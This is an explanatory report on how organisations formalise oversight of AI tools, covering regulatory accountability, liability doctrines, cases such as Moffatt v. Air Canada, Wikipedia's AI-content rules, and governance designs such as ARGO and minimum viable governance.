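Regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area, but it's unclear what those steps are for AI. Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool that tested well, after being advised that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. The average wait for a decision falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome as before. The tool fails the other 5% badly, which would be 1,000 customers at 20,000 cases a year. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that she isn't personally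 culpable, but accepts that a regulator could argue otherwise.

In January 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of the year. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies. The examples create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

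The regime hasn't eliminated informal oversight. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had started using AI tools before they decided who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and governance that the firms added later left gaps in accountability. A senior manager can be formally accountable for an area while an analyst makes its decisions about AI.

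Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that a review of AI in retail finance urged the FCA to clarify how the regime applies when several systems contribute to a decision. Parliament is also considering a bill that would repeal detailed statutory requirements for the documents that record each manager's responsibilities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

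### Voluntary standards on roles

Elsewhere, many organisations take their ideas about AI roles from two voluntary documents. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It requires top management in organisations that adopt it to assign and communicate responsibilities and authority. Its annex says they should also define AI roles and give people a way to report concerns. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

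The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, calls for documented roles, clear lines of communication and an inventory of AI systems. It also calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST doesn't certify organisations that follow the framework.

Neither document obliges a company to appoint anybody, but customers can make compliance a condition of a contract, and legislators can reward it. The AI law that Texas passed in 2025 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The White House budget office, however, has required US federal agencies to name a chief AI officer since 2024.

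### When a voluntary check creates a duty of care

In most of the United States, people have no general duty to protect strangers from harm they didn't cause. But someone who takes on a protective task may have to do it with reasonable care, even without pay. Lawyers call a failure to take that care negligent undertaking.

In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The US Supreme Court accepted that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse there, but held that once it chose to run one and sailors relied on it, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it wasn't.

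Many courts use the test in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. It applies to someone who provides a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. A careless provider may be liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the victim, or if somebody relied on the provider.

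If the insurer is American and a rejected candidate sues over a garbled transcript, her claim would probably fail. She could argue that the recruiter relied on the analyst's approval and would otherwise have asked a lawyer. But the analyst checked the supplier's terms, and a court might well decide that he never undertook to check how the tool handled accents. Section 324A covers physical harm, not financial harm such as losing a job. Other doctrines can cover financial loss from careless information, but she would still have to show that somebody gave such information for her benefit or guidance.

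A hospital could be in a worse position. Suppose a technician informally approves an AI tool that summarises patients' allergies and tells the nurses he has tested its accuracy. The nurses stop checking the original records, and a patient receives a drug that harms her. The technician undertook the relevant check, the nurses relied on it, and the harm is physical. The patient would more likely sue the hospital than the technician, since a hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. Testing the tool could fall within his work even if his job description omits it, because he did it for the hospital's benefit.

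No US court appears to have applied negligent undertaking to an employee's informal approval of an AI tool. If courts did so readily, they might discourage people like the analyst from looking at a tool at all. He can limit the risk by stating what he checked. If he says "I have read the security terms, but nobody has tested the transcripts", colleagues have much less reason to rely on him for the transcripts' accuracy.

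### When outsiders can rely on an informal approval

The analyst may also bind the company to an agreement it never authorised him to make. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person's acts bind an organisation if an outsider reasonably believes that the person has authority to act for it. That belief must be traceable to something the organisation did, such as giving the person a title or letting them handle similar deals, and not just to the person's own claim to have authority.

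The closest precedent involves volunteers answering technical questions. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a company had asked the society about its boiler safety code. One of the company's executives, who was also vice-chairman of a volunteer subcommittee at the society, had helped plan the question. The subcommittee's chairman drafted the answer, and the society sent it on its own letterhead as an "unofficial" communication. The company then used the letter to persuade customers that a rival's safety device was dangerous.

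The US Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The volunteers' opinions carried weight because the society had lent them its reputation. An informal reviewer who replies from a company address, with "IT security" under his name, may get some of his influence the same way.

Suppose the insurer's analyst accepts the transcription supplier's terms online, including a clause that lets the supplier train its models on the interviews. The insurer later objects that he had no authority to accept that clause. If the insurer had let him accept software terms for years and had paid the bills, the supplier would have a good argument that the clause binds the insurer. The argument would be weaker if the supplier knew that the insurer's contracts normally went through its purchasing department, or if the clause was so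 unusual that the supplier should have asked whether the analyst could accept it.

A rejected candidate couldn't use the doctrine of apparent authority against the insurer in this way, because she never dealt with the analyst or relied on his authority. No court appears to have decided whether an employee's informal approval of an AI tool bound the employer under that doctrine.

### When past practice binds an employer

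In unionised American workplaces, an unwritten practice can become part of the agreement between employer and union. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *United Steelworkers v. Warrior & Gulf* (1960), for the practices of an industry as well as those of a workplace. Disputes about such agreements usually go to a private arbitrator.

Arbitrators often use a test from a 1954 decision involving the chemical company Celanese. The practice must be unequivocal, clearly stated and acted on, and must have continued for a reasonable time with both sides' acceptance. This is stricter than H. L. A. Hart's test for a social rule, which colleagues can satisfy without management's agreement.

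Arbitrators also ask whether the employer meant to commit itself. In a 1952 decision at Ford, Harry Shulman pointed out that some ways of working arise by chance, while others are what managers found convenient at the time. Adopting a convenient method doesn't commit the employer to keeping it.

If the insurer's recruiters belong to a union and the company withdraws the transcription tool after two years, they probably can't insist on keeping it, because it is a working method. But if the analyst's email had also promised that managers wouldn't use the transcripts to judge recruiters' performance, and senior managers had knowingly kept that promise for three years, the union could argue that both sides had accepted it as a protection for employees. Evidence that one department had quietly used transcripts in appraisals would weaken the argument, because the practice would no longer be unequivocal.

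No arbitrator seems to have decided such a case about AI in a published award, though arbitrators' decisions often stay private. Only about a tenth of American employees belong to a union, so most couldn't bring this kind of claim.

### Who answers for an AI mistake

In the best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada held the airline responsible without investigating who inside the company had been in charge. Jake Moffatt had booked return flights from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

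Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

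The legal standard was reasonable care, so records of who had tested the chatbot, and how, might have helped the airline. The airline gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company that never assigned this testing to anyone will usually have little such evidence to offer.

The decision has limited legal weight. It settled a small claim on written evidence, with an employee representing the airline, and Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. But the basic principle is old, and companies would struggle to persuade a court that a chatbot, which has no legal personality, should be responsible for its own actions.

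In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that a supplier's screening software discriminated against him. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that the supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it, and in May 2025 she let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case may make the supplier liable too, but it doesn't release the employers from liability.

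In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients and their families say that the health insurer used an algorithm to cut off care, although its policy documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. A federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims continue in February 2025. The insurer denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. If the plaintiffs prove their case, an organisation could be liable for failing to provide oversight it had promised customers, regardless of whether its internal documents assigned that oversight to anyone.

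Courts have looked more closely at who was supposed to check AI output in cases where lawyers filed invented citations. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California used AI to prepare an outline, and colleagues at a second firm turned it into a brief without checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 and penalised no individual lawyer.

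By contrast, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case but didn't penalise their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the problem. The two cases show that a judge may consider an organisation's precautions when deciding whether to penalise it as well as its staff. They can't establish a pattern, though, and lawyers owe courts personal duties that the insurer's analyst doesn't have.

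England's High Court made a broader demand in June 2025, calling on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers use AI properly. The court had considered two cases of false citations, including one in which 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor relied on didn't exist. The judges warned that future hearings could examine whether those leaders had taken such measures, so a junior lawyer's misuse of AI could become a managing partner's problem too.

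### Directors and officers in Delaware

Shareholders may try to hold a company's leaders personally responsible for a lack of oversight. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the business. The doctrine is named after *Caremark* (1996), in which the judge called it possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

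Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders can hold directors liable for failed oversight by showing either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting or control, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Carelessness isn't enough in either case, because the directors must have acted in bad faith. The shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they usually also have to explain why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue, and they have to do this before they can obtain evidence through the lawsuit.

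A few claims get past these obstacles. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was brought after three people died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell. Food safety was essential to the company, which made only ice cream, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. A claim against Boeing's directors over two aircraft crashes also survived a motion to dismiss in 2021 and settled for $237.5 million.

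The *SolarWinds* case of 2022 is a better guide to AI oversight. Hackers had used the company's software to reach its customers, and shareholders alleged that the board had gone 26 months without a report on cybersecurity. The court considered the oversight poor but found no sign of bad faith, and it dismissed the claim. It also doubted that directors should be liable for failing to prevent a business risk when the company itself hadn't broken the law. A board that gives AI to a committee and hears nothing for two years might escape liability for similar reasons.

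Officers owe the duty too, as the court held in a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's. An officer's duty generally covers her own area, though she may have to report a particularly serious warning sign outside it. If nobody is responsible for AI, a shareholder would probably try to hold the chief executive responsible, because his or her area is the whole company. The insurer's analyst isn't an officer and doesn't owe this duty.

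No Delaware court appears to have decided an oversight claim about AI. The first successful claim would more likely concern a system central to the business, such as software that decides insurance claims, than a tool that transcribes job interviews. Even if a case over the transcripts succeeded, any damages would go to the insurer, not to the candidates it had wrongly turned down.

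## How unwritten oversight is turned into formal governance

An organisation formalises unwritten oversight by writing down the rules, naming roles and assigning authority. The insurer would do this by replacing the analyst's emails with a policy and giving someone, perhaps the analyst himself, the job of applying it.

The broadest evidence that companies are formalising oversight comes from Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies of AI work in industry. In studies published up to 2022, individual advocates had usually started the work and improvised as they went. Many developers had never tested a model for unfairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident. From 2023, more participants described set testing procedures, specialised jobs and compulsory checklists. Some companies also judged employees partly on the quality of their documentation.

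Most of this evidence is what people told researchers about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and ask them about it, and two ran controlled experiments. By one count in the review, 130 studies included people from the United States and 62 included people from the UK or the rest of Europe, but only nine included anybody from Asia. (Another passage puts the American share at 38% of studies, not 80%, so the exact balance is unclear.)

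Such samples may overstate the shift. Once companies create responsible AI jobs, researchers can find the people who hold them through professional networks. Suppose that 10% of people who work on AI have such a job in both 2019 and 2024. A researcher who picks interviewees at random in 2019 would expect 10% of them to have one. If in 2024 she picks half at random and finds the other half through a network for people in these jobs, she would expect 55%.

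One study in the review avoids this problem. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is decent evidence that attitudes changed, but it doesn't show that anybody gained the authority to stop a project.

A written procedure can also change very little. Some studies of finance, personnel work and health care found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned them to anyone with the right expertise. Deng and colleagues compare this with Edelman's research on American employers, who set up personnel procedures in response to discrimination law. Courts treated such procedures as evidence of care, even where employers had not changed their practices.

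### What prompts organisations to write rules

New laws, incidents, customers' demands and a growing number of requests can all prompt an organisation to formalise its oversight.

In several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners cited regulation when they asked managers for money and staff. A law can have this effect before anyone enforces it, because companies prepare for it. The EU's decision to postpone the duty to assign human oversight may therefore have delayed some companies' preparations, although nobody seems to have checked.

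An incident gives managers a reason to act quickly. Both police forces that tried Clearview tightened their rules after their use of it became public. Customer demand can have a similar effect before any harm occurs. Two of the studies in the review found that teams got more support for making their models explainable once colleagues could see that customers wanted it.

Informal reviewers eventually get more requests than they can handle. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) argues that ad hoc attention to responsible AI stops being enough once a company uses AI on a large scale. But a backlog leads to a policy only if somebody with authority notices it, and the manager doesn't see the analyst's inbox.

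These triggers often coincide, and people may remember the most respectable one. None of the studies can say which matters most.

An organisation with no regulator to satisfy has to work out its own rules. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about generative AI in software development for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. Of the eight aspects of practice they compared, governance differed most between sectors. An automotive team followed existing safety standards, and export controls limited which AI models a defence company could use. Most of the companies that sold software services had to invent their own governance as they went along, and one had set up an internal centre to work out its methods. The division isn't exact, because the second group includes a regulated payments company.

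The head of a government body's digital platform reported that about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day, although the organisation had no AI policies yet. He compared the situation to the "wild west". His team had made its own rule that a language model must never receive citizens' raw personal data, and it masked the data before sending it to a model. Masking is probably more reliable than the insurer's rule about health information, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But no policy forbade other teams from building a system without it.

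### From old approvals to written rules

No study seems to have followed an organisation step by step as it turned informal AI approvals into a policy. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank that did something comparable with an AI system for detecting fraud. The system's predictions were sound, but staff sent alerts to the wrong team or left them open because nobody was clearly responsible for the next step. Customer service staff sometimes phoned clients about alerts that the fraud team had not yet confirmed.

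The bank mapped how alerts were handled from start to finish and reassigned responsibility for each decision. For example, fraud analysts got clearer authority to close doubtful alerts, and customer service staff now waited for the fraud team to finish its review. The bank also standardised its rules for when to suppress, investigate or escalate an alert. Lanzolla and colleagues report fewer delays and misdirected cases but give no figures.

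If the insurer asked a privacy lawyer to write its first AI policy, she could work in a similar order. She would start by collecting past decisions from the analyst's emails, the help desk's tickets and the expense claims. She would also ask staff what they think they are allowed to do, because some of them follow rules that nobody wrote down, and ask about refused requests, because a team that IT turned down may have no record of it.

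Next she works out which rule people have taken from each decision, and what whoever made the decision actually checked. In doing so, she finds contradictions. For example, the analyst's condition about health information also covers claims calls, but people who claim for an injury have to describe it, so claims staff must have been breaking the condition or leaving out facts they needed.

She can then decide what to do with each rule:

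| Past decision | Problem she finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| No health information in interview transcripts | Recruiters have to record requests for adjustments, such as one from a candidate with epilepsy | Keeps the rule and adds an exception |
| The same condition for claims calls | Callers have to describe their injuries | Withdraws the approval and orders a proper privacy review |
| A second person checks the address on every summary | The supplier repaired the fault in May | Drops the rule |
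| Nobody may quote a transcript | Staff can't use one to answer a candidate's complaint | Limits the ban to rejection letters |

The lawyer could save several weeks by copying every old approval into a register and marking it "approved". Suppose she finds 40 approvals. In ten cases somebody read the supplier's terms, and in the other 30 somebody repeated an earlier answer. An auditor reading the register would reasonably assume that the company had reviewed all 40 tools. A cautious employee who saw "same as recruitment" in an old email might have asked what recruitment had checked, but would have little reason to ask once the approval was in an official register.

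Copying informal approvals into a register would also lose the conditions and facts behind each one. At the engineering consultancy, the IT manager's approval depended on his colleagues' consent and the supplier's terms at the time. An entry that reads "transcription tool: approved for meetings" would extend his approval to disciplinary meetings and make it company policy. A safer register would record the date of each decision, what somebody checked, and whether anyone has reviewed it since.

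Cancelling everything would be just as careless, because the analyst's condition about health was sensible and staff have learned which tools work. The lawyer could let low-risk uses continue until a fixed date while she first examines the tools that affect people's jobs, claims or health. People seldom remove rules later, so this is also her best chance to drop the useless ones.

The insurer still has to give somebody a full mandate to apply the policy. If it only publishes the rules, recruiters with a difficult case will go back to the analyst.

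### How Wikipedia wrote its rules on AI text

English Wikipedia has a rare public record of how individual cases led to a written rule. Its volunteer editors argue about rules on open pages and adopt them by consensus. Their policies already required reliable sources, so they could delete AI-written text with invented references before they had any rule about AI.

Wikipedia's list of its discussions about AI begins in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. In February 2023 editors suggested that people should disclose their use of AI. A month later they considered tagging AI-assisted edits but concluded that this was impractical with the technology of the time. During 2023 many editors thought a ban would be too harsh, because AI could make volunteers more productive.

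Some editors compared suspicious articles and noticed the same unnatural phrases in them. They founded a cleanup project in 2023 and later wrote a guide to the signs of AI writing. The guide helped editors recognise similar cases, although it could not forbid anything.

The first binding rules were narrow. In August 2025, Wikipedia editors agreed that they could nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. Obvious cases included articles that still contained a chatbot's reply to the user. By then, AI rules were scattered across several policies and guidelines. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a report by the educational charity Wiki Education, lists separate bans on AI-generated images and on AI text in discussions.

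On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a two-sentence general guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes in full. It acknowledged that language models can be useful but ruled out using them to generate new articles "from scratch". This left an odd gap, because the guideline didn't stop an editor from having a chatbot write a long new section in an existing article.

A proposal to replace the short guideline with a fuller one failed, despite agreement that Wikipedia needed something better. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, problems with AI text were by then producing more and more administrative reports and overwhelming editors. Lebleu, the editor who founded the cleanup project, proposed another version and told 404 Media that the mood had been shifting from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

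Wikipedia editors accepted this version on 20 March 2026, by 40 votes to 2 according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. It prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may use them for translation, under a separate guideline, and to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as a person checks the changes and the model adds no content of its own.

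Beutler Ink, a consultancy that follows Wikipedia closely, says the ban was not caused by TomWikiAssist, a suspected AI agent that had written several articles earlier that month. The earlier proposals and the growing number of reports support that view.

For some editors, the vote confirmed a rule they already followed. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, says that AI text had been "really frowned upon for a while" and that it was good to make this official. By H. L. A. Hart's test, such disapproval suggests that a rule existed before anybody formally adopted it. Writing it down still required editors to agree on its exceptions and allowed newcomers to read it.

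The ban was still in force in late October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Wikipedia expects editors to generally follow its guideline on writing articles with large language models, but allows for exceptions, so the rule is weaker than the word "ban" suggests. Enforcement also depends on spotting AI text. In September 2026, Wikipedia introduced a filter for citations that may come from AI, and its editing software began warning people who paste text with traces of chatbot output.

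Wikipedia took more than three years to get from the first discussion to the broad rule. Part of that time was useful, because editors learned what AI text looked like and which uses they wanted to keep. A company could follow the same path, but it would lack some of Wikipedia's advantages. Anyone can read the old arguments on Wikipedia, and the people who handled the cases also had the authority to adopt the rule. At the insurer, the old decisions are in one man's inbox, and he has no authority to turn them into policy.

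### Who should decide under the new rules

A company that has written down its rules can give every decision to one central committee. Staff then know whom to ask, and similar requests are more likely to get the same answer. But every request has to wait for the same few people.

*Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* describes how the move to formal governance went wrong at a global financial services firm it calls FinCo. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet interviewed 17 of the firm's leaders in 2025. After employees began using AI tools without permission in late 2022, FinCo spent close to a year writing a comprehensive policy, with hundreds of people involved. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones every quarter.

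The policy was out of date by the time FinCo finished it. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data took six months to get approval. Monthly meetings alone would account for at most one month of that delay. The committees had more proposals than they could handle, and the risk, compliance, legal, purchasing and architecture teams had each developed their own criteria. Employees also needed approval from both the lawyers and a committee to use the secure internal chatbot FinCo had built for experiments.

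A large group of companies can share standards while letting each company make its own decisions. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, called ARGO. It is based on an assessment, from June 2024 to May 2025, of a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units.

The multinational already had a charter of AI principles, but business units interpreted it differently. Its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts, much as informal oversight does. Developers had tools for measuring fairness but didn't know which measure suited their project. There was often no single route for escalating a risky project, and business units didn't consistently share lessons from past problems.

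ARGO divides the work into three layers. The group sets minimum standards, including a checklist for identifying high-risk uses and a clear definition of who is responsible for what. A central team provides tools, training and advice. The business units apply the standards, monitor their own systems and report incidents. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues advise the group to put "visibility over control", meaning it should know where its companies use AI without approving every use.

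The researchers developed ARGO from the assessment but did not test whether it works. They had no direct access to the systems' code or data. They studied only AI that the multinational had developed itself, which would have excluded the insurer's transcription tool. Five of the nine authors worked for LVMH, the luxury goods group that took part in the research. These five knew the organisation well but also had an interest in a design that suited it.

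In March 2026, van der Meulen and colleagues proposed minimum viable governance, which concerns how much review a project needs. They define it as the least governance that manages risk effectively while still letting an organisation pursue opportunities. They recommend rules that are easy to change, controls built into the AI tools, coordination between the departments that review those tools, and attention to what the organisation loses by waiting.

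One heavily regulated organisation in the study sorted projects into three tiers by risk. A committee examined the high-risk projects. Teams with medium-risk projects could go ahead on a platform with built-in controls, and those with low-risk projects used approved tools. The organisation later checked whether the risk of old projects had changed, and it abolished committees it no longer needed.

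Sorting proposals by risk can greatly shorten a review queue. If a committee can examine ten proposals a month but receives 30, its backlog grows by 20 a month. If 24 of the 30 look low-risk and go ahead without review, the committee has only six to examine. But if 5% of the proposals that look low-risk are dangerous, about 14 dangerous projects a year will start without a review. The design therefore needs the later second look.

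The three designs have different weak points:

| | Central committee | ARGO | Minimum viable governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a low-risk use | The committee | The business unit | The team, within set limits |
| How the centre learns of it | It receives a request | The business unit reports it | Through intake forms and automatic logs |
| Most likely failure | Long queues | Uneven decisions | Risky projects that look harmless |

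An organisation could also combine the two, since ARGO mainly determines where people make decisions and minimum viable governance determines how closely they examine each one. A corporate group could let its companies decide for themselves and still recommend the three tiers to them all. The insurer, with one office and a few dozen tools, might need only a part-time reviewer, a short list of approved uses, and a manager who can overrule the reviewer.

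There is little evidence on which design works best. Van der Meulen and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations that were good at keeping policies to a minimum made complex decisions in half the time, but those organisations may have been better run in general. The research also concerned policies in general and appeared in January 2023, before most companies had any experience with generative AI.

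### Whether formal review drives staff to workarounds

Critics of formal review argue that it can make oversight worse, because staff who are tired of waiting use AI secretly. FinCo is the best-documented example. When official approval took too long, teams went back to unapproved tools, and suppliers began to pitch directly to managers who couldn't get approval from the committees. FinCo's leaders reported that shadow AI had spread more widely than before the rules. The board then ordered an urgent redesign.

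This is good evidence that delay pushed some teams into workarounds, but it can't show how much of the increase the delays caused. AI tools became better and more familiar over the same period, so shadow AI might have grown at FinCo even without committees. The interviewees were also leaders, who may not know why employees used a particular tool.

Other organisations report similar trouble. Akira Bell, who runs IT and security at the research company Mathematica, told a conference panel in May 2026 that the ways people got around governance "kept me up at night". According to TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, her company stopped using the word "governance" internally and presented the rules as help for staff. A friendlier name may make people more willing to ask, but it won't help if the answer still takes six months. A bank in the study by Bosch and colleagues required a person to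 be involved in every AI system, yet employees still copied AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from.

Shadow AI also grows where there is little formal review. FinCo's employees used unapproved tools before it had any AI committees, and staff at the Kenyan public organisation used them while formal controls lagged behind. In IBM's studies of breached organisations, shadow AI incidents more than doubled in a year while strict approval processes became less common. If strict approval were the main cause of shadow AI, we would expect incidents to have fallen, though the comparison is only suggestive because each year's sample was new.

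Defenders of formal review can therefore accept that FinCo's process was bad and still support review. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend giving staff a safe tool they can use immediately, and tracking how long decisions take and how many incidents occur. If waiting times and shadow AI both increase, the organisation probably has too much review. More incidents, or gaps in the records, suggest it has too little.

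They also want organisations to replace some advance approvals with monitoring. A health care organisation they studied routed the use of its language models through software that records every exchange and filters out content that breaks its policies. But monitoring has to work well to replace a reviewer, and TechTarget cites research by the analyst firm Omdia which found that companies were struggling to monitor AI as quickly as they adopted it.

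Built-in controls also work better for some risks than for others. FinCo's chatbot masked personal details and blocked outgoing internet traffic, which made leaks less likely. A similar tool at the insurer could hide every candidate's name, but a recruiter could still use it to reject people based on garbled transcripts. Somebody would have to decide whether that use is acceptable.

The right response also depends on whether staff are avoiding a delay or a refusal. If a recruiter uses an unapproved summarising tool because the committee meets only once a quarter, the insurer can fix the problem by answering faster. But if the insurer has refused a tool that scores candidates' facial expressions and a recruiter still wants it, a faster answer won't satisfy her. The insurer would have to explain the refusal, offer her an alternative if it can, and check whether she has bought the tool anyway.
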